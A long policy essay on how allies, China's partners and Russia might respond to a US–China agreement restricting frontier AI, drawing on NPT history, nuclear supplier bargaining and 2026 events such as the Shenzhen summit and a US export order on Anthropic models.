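The assurances don't fully explain the timing, since Washington had offered several of them by spring 1967. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a coalition government too divided to decide. Strauß was ready to break up the conservatives' joint group in parliament over the treaty, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 made the dispute worse. Hughes had found at least one minister, Herbert Wehner, who was simply for the NPT, so an American diplomat was exaggerating in 1967 when claiming that none of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported it.

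The election of September 1969 ended the deadlock. Brandt became chancellor of a government without the conservatives and signed the treaty on 28 November. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and had argued a year earlier that this policy wouldn't be credible unless West Germany signed. Even opponents of the treaty such as Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, admitted that, given its past, West Germany could hardly be the only state to refuse without seeming to want a bomb. France or Japan wouldn't face the same stigma for refusing to sign an AI agreement, so Washington could put less moral pressure on them.

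West Germany still would not ratify until EURATOM and the IAEA had reached an inspection agreement, a condition set out in its declarations, which are reprinted in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). France, a member of EURATOM but not of the NPT, delayed the talks by demanding an exemption from EURATOM's own inspections. EURATOM and the IAEA signed the agreement in 1973, and Brandt then sent parliament a ratification bill. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973) lists "none" (*keine*) under "alternatives". The Bundestag voted in February 1974, and West Germany ratified on 2 May 1975. By waiting five and a half years, it avoided committing itself to inspections before it knew the terms.

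### Japan and a nuclear-armed China

Japan's situation was closer to the one an AI agreement would create, because the NPT gave privileged status to its neighbour China. The American *Intelligence Memorandum* on the negotiations lists Japan among the countries with reservations.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. In the meantime it sought inspection terms as good as EURATOM's, and in August 1975 President Ford confirmed that the American commitment to defend Japan covered nuclear attack.

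Japan, a major American ally, has accepted China's privileged nuclear status before. But American nuclear weapons could deter China from using its own against Japan, which took away much of the advantage they gave China. The United States could similarly use its AI to help protect Japan from Chinese cyberattacks, but that protection couldn't stop Chinese companies with better AI from taking business from Japanese ones. Japan would need access to American models good enough to compete, as well as a promise of protection.

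### Yalta again

The Shenzhen summit between Trump, Putin and Xi in November 2026 revived the complaint about deals made over allies' heads. That day, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was hosting more than 25 leaders in Berlin. He dismissed the summit as a photo opportunity and said that a "Yalta format" couldn't bring peace to Ukraine, according to Exame's *Chanceler alemão diz que encontro entre Trump, Putin e Xi Jinping* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was calmer. tportal's *Merz povukao povijesnu paralelu* quotes him as saying that the Shenzhen declaration didn't reorganise the world and wasn't his idea of Yalta.

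Merz was talking about Ukraine, so his remarks are only indirect evidence about AI. He welcomed the American effort to restart talks with Russia and hoped to work with Washington as a team, but he objected to leaving Ukraine and Europe out of the negotiations. If he applied the same standard to the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump announced the next day, he would want Europe included in the talks before Washington and Beijing settled the terms.

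When reporters asked Putin about the comparison with Yalta, he replied that Yalta hadn't divided the world and had only recorded an existing reality, according to Realitatea's *Cancelarul Germaniei ironizează întâlnirea dintre Donald Trump și Xi Jinping*. Supporters of a two-holder AI agreement could make the same defence, and it's a fairly good one while no third state has a comparable model. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London was more critical of the summit. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

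### The June suspension

Allies had already seen how quickly they could lose access to American AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

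The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and worked to restore access.

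Allied citizens lost access even though Washington was reacting to a security problem and had no quarrel with its allies. The British government's AI Security Institute had even helped test Fable 5 before its release. The January 2025 diffusion rule had put eighteen countries in a favoured group, but the June order covered every foreigner.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty, and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips (am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026)). If Britain spent it all on H100s at $25,000 each, it would get roughly 60,000, about a twentieth of what the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee holds. Those chips would help Britain run models but not replace American ones.

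American customers lost access to the models too, which gave Washington a reason to end the suspension quickly. If American companies learn to check their customers' nationality, a future government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing its own voters.

Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad adds to the problem, because it would discourage building in Germany or Japan. An ally can at least inspect a data centre it hosts, and could try to keep it running in a dispute, but it can do neither if the data centre is in Texas.

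### China's partners

China's partners would have to accept the United States' privileged status. Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States has attacked, would have to promise not to build frontier AI and accept the United States' right to build it. Pakistan might mind less, because India would have to make the same promise. Most of China's other partners couldn't train a frontier model soon, so they would be giving up a distant possibility.

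Beijing would have less to reassure its partners with than Washington would. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, so it couldn't offer most of them a guarantee like the one West Germany and Japan received from the United States. It would have to rely on offering them money and access to models and chips. The Soviet Union had a formal alliance with China in 1963 and still couldn't persuade it to accept the Soviet test ban treaty with the Americans.

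### Promises that are hard to withdraw

Suppose having its own advanced models is worth 6 to an ally, and using the holders' better ones is worth 10. If it gives up its own and then loses access, it gets 1. If the probability of losing access is *p*, giving up its own models is worth 10 − 9*p*, so the ally should accept only if *p* is below about 44%. If Washington is most likely to cut it off during a crisis, when having no access might be worth −10, *p* has to be below 20%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an ally might refuse even if it thought a cut-off unlikely.

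A right to resume development would reduce the loss. If the ally could fall back on something worth 4, it could accept a *p* of up to about 67%. West Germany's reservation about its supreme interests had some value because its reactors and engineers would still have been useful ten years later. An AI company that stopped training would lose its researchers and fall behind the frontier. The right would be worth much more if the ally could keep a research team and enough chips in reserve, but both holders might see that as preparation to break out of the agreement.

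Consulting allies would be easier than giving them a vote on the technical limits, but their advice would also be easier to ignore. A vote would be better, but under the MIRI draft, China could block any ally's admission to the council. Allies might have more influence through the supply chain, since the United States relies on Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese companies to make its chips. An agreement could allow those suppliers to suspend deliveries if Washington withdrew access without cause. Germany and Britain have less to withhold, so they would need the suppliers to act for them.

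The most reliable assurance would be a copy of an American model in a sealed data centre on the ally's territory, which the ally could run if Washington cut off the normal service. NATO's nuclear arrangements, which Moscow accepted in 1966, were a little like this, since the allies would get the American weapons only in a war. Beijing would have to accept that Washington could lose control of a model in Japan, and Washington would have to give up the ability to switch that model off.

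## Could other states play the two holders against each other?

An ally that asks Washington for a sealed copy of an American model has a better chance of getting it if China is offering something too. The same is true of any third state that both holders want on their side.

### The price of a partner

Suppose that a state loses 4 units of value by promising not to develop frontier AI, and that its partnership (its market, its votes at the UN, its sites for data centres) is worth 10 to whichever holder gets it. If the holders agree on a common offer, they need to offer just over 4. If they compete, they will raise their offers towards 10, because either would rather give 9 than lose the partner. If they jointly threaten a penalty of 3 for refusing, such as cutting off chips, an offer of just over 1 is enough. So the same state could get anything from about 1 to about 10, depending mainly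 on whether the holders work together.

These numbers are invented, and few real states are worth the same to both sides. If a country were worth 10 to China and 7 to the United States, China could win it by offering just over 7.

Competition can also eliminate the promise to abstain. Suppose a state's abstention is worth 3 to each holder, whichever of them wins the state as a partner, and the state requires 4 to abstain. Together the holders gain 6, so paying the 4 is worthwhile. A holder bidding alone gains only 3, and a rival that doesn't ask for the promise can make an equally attractive offer for 4 less. Both holders therefore stop asking for it, and the state keeps its own frontier AI and is still paid for its partnership.

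### Selling reactors

In the 1950s the superpowers competed over sharing nuclear technology before they cooperated. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, find that Soviet attempts to shame the United States led to Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology to keep client states loyal and attract new ones. Moscow tried to outbid it with its own programme. The two then created the IAEA together because their sharing, already under way, had begun to threaten their dominance over their own followers.

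Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers explains much about which states got the bomb. Buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other for better prices, better equipment and looser conditions. A supplier cartel stops this, but the great powers have to organise it, which is harder when their rivalry is intense.

To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of nearly 1,700 reactors and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Seven of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, before the exporters had an effective cartel. Two more did so by 1990, and only North Korea did so between 1991 and 2014. The early total slightly overstates the support for the theory, because it includes the United States, which could not have bought a bomb programme from anyone.

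India shows how the bargaining worked. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials wouldn't say whether they had a deal with Moscow, and later told the Americans how much the Soviet Union could offer. American companies went on to build India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first plutonium plant. Washington's financial terms were better than Moscow's would have been. Each superpower wanted the sale partly because it feared the other wouldn't do enough to prevent an Indian bomb.

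Much of the competition was between American allies, though. One British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain gave India the design for a better reactor than the one France had proposed. India also refused international inspections of the facilities it imported and negotiated separate terms with each supplier.

South Korea tried the same approach twenty years later. Washington suggested a reprocessing centre that several countries would share, to lure South Korea away from the plutonium plant France was offering. The South Koreans welcomed this as another offer to play off against the French one. Washington then pressured the sellers instead. France agreed to withdraw if compensated, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and in January 1976 South Korea began to back down.

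The Romanian case is more mixed. In 1967 Moscow offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it used Soviet fuel and sent the spent fuel back. Romania got easier terms from Canada, whose package was so generous that the head of the Canadian supplier asked, "Are we that desperate?" In 1978, two years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its rules, a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for recovering plutonium, charging less than the American bidder and accepting less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985.

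Gheorghe counts Romania as a success for the cartel because the country could never buy what it needed for an industrial-scale plant. That is fair, but the sale also shows how a member with a grievance can undercut the others. In this case the member was France, which thought the cartel's rules threatened its standing as a leading nuclear exporter.

The political scientist Bryan Early (2020) thinks the overall trend has simpler explanations. He points out that nonproliferation rules multiplied over the same decades, and that suppliers learned from India's test what was dangerous to sell. Either could have reduced sales even if the great powers had been on worse terms. The theory also doesn't easily explain the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were very bad but they still ran the suppliers' group together without interruption.

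Early's objections weaken the claim about great-power rivalry more than the claim about bargaining. The Indian and South Korean records show in some detail that buyers did better when sellers competed. If a cartel can survive a decade of poor relations between its leading members, that is encouraging for a US–China agreement.

### What each side offers now

The American AI Exports Program sells complete systems, from chips and data tools to models, security and applications. Groups of companies assemble these packages, and according to the Department of Commerce (2026), approved groups can get priority for export licences, access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that in November the department chose 33 groups from 78 applications. Selection does not come with a contract.

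Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme will mostly approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If so, it gives buyers little that they couldn't get from the companies directly.

One of the rules could help buyers, however. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, applicants must identify their foreign competition in each target market. Their case is generally stronger where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", currently China. A government that wants Washington's attention therefore has a reason to invite a Chinese bid.

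The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries it launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chain for chips and AI. On 15 November 2026, ten governments, including India, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed its San Francisco Declaration (Business Standard, *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*, 2026). The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms cooperation on keeping sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" and sets up working groups. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* says the real test is whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure.

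Singapore signed too, and the next day Washington released its rule on rented computing, which also restricts chip sales to Singapore. Joining an American group evidently doesn't guarantee favourable treatment.

China offers open-weight models, cheap online access to its companies' best models, and training through the World AI Cooperation Organization. It can't yet offer many chips. A government doesn't always have to choose between China and the United States, though. It can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia hardware, which gets it something from both countries without having to bargain with either.

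### Who has gained from having two offers

The United Arab Emirates has probably done best. Its main AI company, G42, used to buy from Huawei and invest in Chinese technology companies. It cut those ties under American pressure, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The diffusion rule would still have limited the whole country to about 50,000 H100s. The US then abandoned the rule, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer and much faster GB300 chips for G42 alone.

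China was only part of the reason. The Emirates also had cheap energy and promised to invest heavily in the United States. And G42 got its terms by giving up its Chinese suppliers, so it can't easily make the same threat again.

Egypt's gain is less certain. Huawei's interest in the country's data centre drew a rival American bid, but no published terms show that Egypt got a better deal.

A state that deals with both sides can attract suspicion instead of a better offer, and Malaysia may be an example. It considered Huawei chips for a government AI project, and the November rule then restricted chip sales to Malaysia as well. The stated reason was the risk that chips would end up in China, and nothing published links the decision to Huawei.

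The three cases suggest that Washington responds to Chinese competition when it wants a country as a customer. Only one case produced a clear gain, so they don't show that playing the holders against each other usually works.

### States that supply the chips

Some states have much more to bargain with. In a post on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how narrow the AI chip supply chain is. TSMC makes almost all AI processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the processors' finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

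ASML's machines would be worth a great deal to China, which can't buy them or make its own. In the illustration, the Netherlands might be worth 30 to Beijing rather than 10. But that depends on the Netherlands being able to sell the machines, which Washington can obstruct because they contain American parts. Taiwan can't plausibly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. These states can therefore do little to play the holders against each other. Their leverage is mostly over the United States, which needs them to keep refusing China.

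Any one supplier could demand a lot in return, but they couldn't all do so at once. Suppose the supply of chips is worth 30 to Washington and each of three suppliers can stop it alone. If each demands 15, the total is more than the supply is worth, and Washington has a strong reason to move production home. So far the suppliers don't seem to have demanded much jointly. Japan and South Korea are among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, but the Netherlands and Taiwan are not.

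China has a similar hold over minerals. Hindustan Times puts China's share of processing at about 90% and its share of permanent magnets at 94%. Other countries that could mine or process these minerals, such as Australia, therefore matter more to Washington than their AI industries would suggest.

### What a state can lose

A state that goes too far in playing the two holders against each other can lose access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status under American export controls. The Bureau could also blacklist the foreign companies involved.

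This is the penalty in the illustration, but only one holder is threatening it, so it works only while Huawei has few chips to spare.

Open-weight models also reduce the penalty for refusing. If a state that refuses can use downloaded models to recover 2 of the 3 points it would otherwise lose, the effective penalty is 1, and the holders have to offer just over 3 instead of just over 1. The best of these models are only months behind the frontier, so they are a good fallback for many purposes.

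But the fallback depends partly on the holders continuing to compete, since an agreement would probably stop Chinese companies from publishing new weights. The models that states had already downloaded would gradually fall behind, and states would still need chips to run them.

### Could a coalition contain the states outside it?

The MIRI team argues that its agreement could work without every country joining. To attract members, the coalition would offer access to its computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and couldn't sell their AI services to members. Their existing chips would wear out or become outdated. The agreement would also bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence,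 the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

The team admits that states outside the coalition would cause problems even if they never built superintelligence. Monitoring them costs money, researchers could move to those states, and coalition members could secretly do banned work there. The team also concedes that years of progress in algorithms elsewhere could in theory cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips.

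Most of this is convincing if both holders comply. A country without its own chip industry couldn't replace what the United States, China and their allies withheld. But the team assumes that both holders are in the agreement. The harder case is a holder that signs and then supplies a country outside it.

If China did this, the outsider would get Huawei chips, Chinese engineers and perhaps a model's weights. Huawei's small output would help limit the damage if the aim were only to keep others from the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed would need more than nine months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export rules.

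The MIRI draft is much easier to break, because its limit on training is only 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that in about a month. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 80 times as many. A lower limit means a supplier has to send fewer chips to help someone exceed it, so a shortage of Chinese chips would offer very little protection.

The penalties would also be weaker. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can deal with states that pursue forbidden technology, but North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions. Both countries got enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the suppliers' cartel, and Gheorghe concludes from their cases that sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack are unlikely to stop a state that has another supplier.

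The great powers could isolate Pakistan, a minor supplier, but they could hardly isolate China, which could also veto the coalition's decisions. If the United States acted alone to disable a data centre in a third country, it might kill Chinese engineers and start a larger conflict.

An American breach would be worse. Nearly all the equipment the coalition would withhold comes from American companies or American allies. If Washington supplied Japan or the Emirates, China could restrict minerals, but the outsider would not need China's chips. China could respond by supplying countries of its own choosing or by publishing the weights of its best models, and then states that neither holder had meant to help would also have frontier AI.

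## What would Russia do if it were left out?

Sanctions and the threat of sabotage might stop most outsiders from breaking an AI agreement. They would work poorly against Russia, which is already under heavy sanctions and has about 5,420 nuclear warheads. It can also veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. Yet Russia has no frontier model and few of the chips needed to train one. The NPT recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states, but a US–China agreement on AI would give it the same status as any other country left out.

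### A nuclear power far from the frontier

The best-known Russian models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and Alice AI, from the search company Yandex. Putin saw both at Sber's annual AI conference in 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Путин: Россия продолжит развивать суверенные технологии ИИ* (2026). In November 2025, Sber published the weights of a GigaChat model with about 700 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch. Yandex has relied more on China, and acknowledged in early 2025 that its YandexGPT 5 Pro started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

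Russia is short of advanced chips. Yandex's Chervonenkis, for years the highest-ranked Russian machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, installed before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They are equivalent to about 500 H100s, less than a two-thousandth of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. Running at 40% of its peak speed, Chervonenkis would need over three years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. Russia certainly has more chips than this, some of them smuggled, so one machine gives only a rough idea of the gap. But American rules forbid sales of advanced chips to Russia, and Russian chip factories are roughly two decades behind the most advanced ones.

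Putin claimed to reporters in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that Russia has "global advantages" in AI. TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere* reports that he linked these advantages to nuclear power, hydropower and reserves of oil and gas. Cheap electricity is an advantage in AI for a country that has the chips to use it.

A week later, at Sber's 2026 conference, he was more cautious. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes him as saying that the cost of the most advanced models "is constantly increasing" and that competing would take huge new investments. He also doubted that such projects would pay off and warned of the risk to the banks that lend to them. He doesn't seem to expect Russia to reach the frontier soon.

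### What Moscow says it wants

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2026 he called that belief outdated and said that even the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, according to TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*. He may be right, but countries that lack the latest generation have an obvious motive to believe this.

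Putin has been more consistent in opposing a monopoly. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that he warned against Western control of the technology a few years ago, and in 2026 he predicted that AI would become a public good "impossible to monopolize". He wants Russia to have its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Otherwise, he said, someone could press a "button" and everything would stop working, or covertly use the software for their own purposes. He also worries that a model trained on foreign values will pass them on to millions of Russians.

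These views make it hard to win Russia over with incentives. Online access to the holders' models would give Washington or Beijing the control Putin fears. Ordinary Russians may feel differently. In the same speech, Putin complained that employees and officials were already using foreign models for work without permission.

Russia supports rules made by many states in international bodies, as long as they don't restrict its armed forces. In July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China, India and Brazil, called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Russia also signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But in 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

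The Kremlin seems to have said little about the US–China AI dialogue. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 25 September that Moscow would follow US–China relations because they mattered to the whole world, but he was answering questions about trade and sanctions. On state television two days later, the historian Andrei Sidorov said that Russia ought to take part in the AI dialogue. Vesti's *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Russia was absent because the United States and China really do lead in AI. Sidorov doesn't speak for the government, but this is a notable admission for a Russian state channel to broadcast.

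### An equal in Shenzhen, but not on AI

The Shenzhen summit gave Russia equal standing with two much richer countries. The declaration begins by describing the three as permanent members of the Security Council, and its last point concerns nuclear war. Putin told the other two leaders that as "victors in World War II" they shared responsibility for peace, according to Daily Sabah. Jonathan Eyal, who criticised the summit, thought Putin had gained credibility and escaped "pariah status", The Korea Times reports.

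The declaration doesn't mention AI, though the leaders did discuss it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that AI creates opportunities and threats, and that the three had talked about this. He evidently didn't consider it a main topic. Expert's *Владимир Путин выступил на пресс-конференции* (2026), a longer account of his press conference, lists UN reform, nuclear proliferation, freedom of navigation and the International Criminal Court among the subjects discussed, but not AI.

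Trump and Xi had met separately before Putin joined them. The understanding on human control of military AI came from the two of them, as did the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day. So Russia could discuss the dangers of AI with the other two, but they don't appear to have asked it to agree to anything.

Russia may not get another chance soon, because Putin said the three hadn't agreed to meet regularly, though China's foreign minister promised further coordination among officials. Vedomosti reports that on 27 November Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, said the United States and China were interested in joint AI projects with Russia. Even if that is true, a joint project wouldn't give Russia a say in the rules.

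### Asking for a seat, or using the veto

Russia could demand to be a third holder because of its nuclear rank. It would have little to lose by asking, but granting the request would create serious problems for the United States and China. With a veto on a council like the one in the MIRI draft, Russia could hold up inspections or new technical limits until it got something else it wanted, such as relief from sanctions. If having nuclear warheads were enough to earn a place, Britain, France, India and Pakistan would also have a claim.

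The holders could more safely offer Russia a seat in talks about AI and nuclear forces, where its rank reflects its capabilities. The nuclear-risk dialogue promised in Shenzhen would suit these talks. Russia could start by adopting the 2024 American and Chinese commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. That might not satisfy Moscow, but it would address the use of AI that threatens Russia most directly.

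If the holders refused, Russia could block enforcement in the Security Council. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, which was supplying Russia with weapons. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its monitors. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team.

A Russian veto at the UN Security Council would probably do similar damage to an AI agreement. Washington and Beijing could still impose their main penalty, withholding chips, without the Council's permission. But they would need the Council to make sanctions binding on every country or to authorise force against a data centre. Without a binding resolution, states such as India or Brazil could refuse to cooperate and still claim to be obeying international law. Russia could also sell its protection to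 a state that wanted to break the rules.

### Depending on China

If it were left out, Russia might hope that China, as a holder, would look after Russian interests, much as China made an exception for Pakistan in the nuclear regime. Putin told Xi in February 2026 that he was ready for the "closest possible coordination" at the UN, in BRICS and elsewhere, according to Interfax's *Russia ready for further close coordination with China in global, regional affairs* (2026). In May the two signed a declaration on a multipolar world, days after Trump left Beijing (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin and Xi Jinping hold warm meeting in Beijing* (2026)).

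So far China has supported both the UN, where Russia has a place, and its own dialogue with the United States, which doesn't include Russia. On 28 September a reporter asked whether that dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, but he also called the dialogue an integral part of building stable relations with Washington (Xinhua).

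China could offer Russia online access to its best models at little risk to an agreement, which would probably allow such access for every abstaining state. But China would control that access and could cut it off. Russia couldn't bargain very hard over the terms, because its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's and Western sanctions leave it few other suppliers.

If China gave Russia the weights of a frontier model, or enough Huawei chips to train one, it would seriously breach the agreement and could end it. China would also risk American retaliation. On 19 September Trump signed a law that allows tariffs of up to 100% on countries that buy Russian oil and gas, including China, according to Vedomosti. The law is evidence that Washington could retaliate, but weaker evidence that it would, since by late that month the Kremlin still didn't know whether Trump would use it against Beijing.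 Huawei's shortage of chips is probably the stronger obstacle for now.

### Open models, stolen models and a safe place to train

Russia's easiest option would be to keep building on models that others have published, as Yandex has already done. This costs little, and Russian developers can retrain the models on Russian data and at least partly remove the values Putin dislikes. An agreement that only banned new frontier models might even allow this approach, though it would keep Russia behind the frontier.

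Theft could bring Russia much closer to the frontier. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. A stolen AI model could be put to use much faster than a bomb design, since a model with a trillion parameters can run on one or two servers with eight modern AI chips each. Even Chervonenkis, a Yandex supercomputer, could probably run dozens of copies. That would be enough for an intelligence agency or a team of hackers, though not for a whole economy.

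Russia would have to steal again whenever the holders produced something better. If caught, it could expect more sanctions and perhaps retaliation in kind. The worst consequence for the agreement might be suspicion between the holders. If a frontier model turned up in Moscow, Washington would have to decide whether Russian spies had stolen it or China had handed it over, and the evidence might look much the same in either case.

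Russia could also host developers whose own governments had signed the agreement. Putin already advertises the country as a "good partner" for anyone who wants to develop AI (KP.ru, *Путин прокомментировал конкурентные преимущества России в области ИИ*, 2026), and he has ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants to power it (Sputnik). Members of the agreement might seize or disable a small state's hardware, which the MIRI team proposes as a last resort, but few would support an attack on a data centre in Siberia.

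How much Russia's absence matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Russia is unlikely to get enough chips soon for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but the Chervonenkis supercomputer alone, with chips from before the invasion, could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. An agreement with very low limits would therefore need Russia's participation, while one that restricted only frontier training runs could work without it for several years.

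### Relying on the arsenal

If Russia feared that the United States or China was close to a decisive strategic advantage, it could threaten war to stop it. The nuclear doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russian sovereignty. But an AI training run isn't an attack, and a threat to start a nuclear war over one would be hard to believe. Russia would also have trouble judging when to make the threat, because it would have to rely on spies while the United States and China inspected each other's data centres. Sharing some inspection results with Moscow might therefore be worth the loss of secrecy.

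Russia would more likely respond by building weapons that an AI couldn't easily find or disarm. In 2018 Putin similarly unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both meant to get past American missile defences. New weapons would be expensive, and they might lead the United States to enlarge its arsenal, which would make China even less willing to limit its forces. But the new weapons wouldn't help any third state train a model, so the ban on frontier AI could survive them. They might even help the agreement a little by making a bid for dominance look less likely to succeed.

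### Britain and France

Britain and France also rank higher in nuclear weapons than in AI, though the mismatch is smaller than Russia's. Britain has roughly 225 warheads and France about 290. Neither was at the Shenzhen summit, but both would have to restrain companies that already build advanced models, Google DeepMind and Mistral, while Russia would mostly give up its ambition to build them.

Russia is harder to win over in one respect, because the holders have much less to threaten it with. In Verdier's model, the smaller the penalty for refusing, the larger the reward has to be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 5 by going its own way and that the penalty, a loss of chips and models, is 3. Britain, which has American chips to lose, would join for a reward of 2. Russia has already lost them because of the war in Ukraine and would not get them back by joining, so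 it would need a reward of 5. Russia's gain from going its own way may well be smaller than Britain's, but the lack of a penalty still raises the reward it would need.

The holders could make up the difference by lifting sanctions as part of the deal. That would require a concession from the United States, which imposed the sanctions for reasons unrelated to AI. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the summit with Putin and Xi "a betrayal of the United States".

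Even with sanctions relief, Washington would have reason to doubt a Russian promise. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme to make them. The United States and China would want inspectors in Russian data centres, but Putin insists that Russia itself must set the safety requirements for its models.
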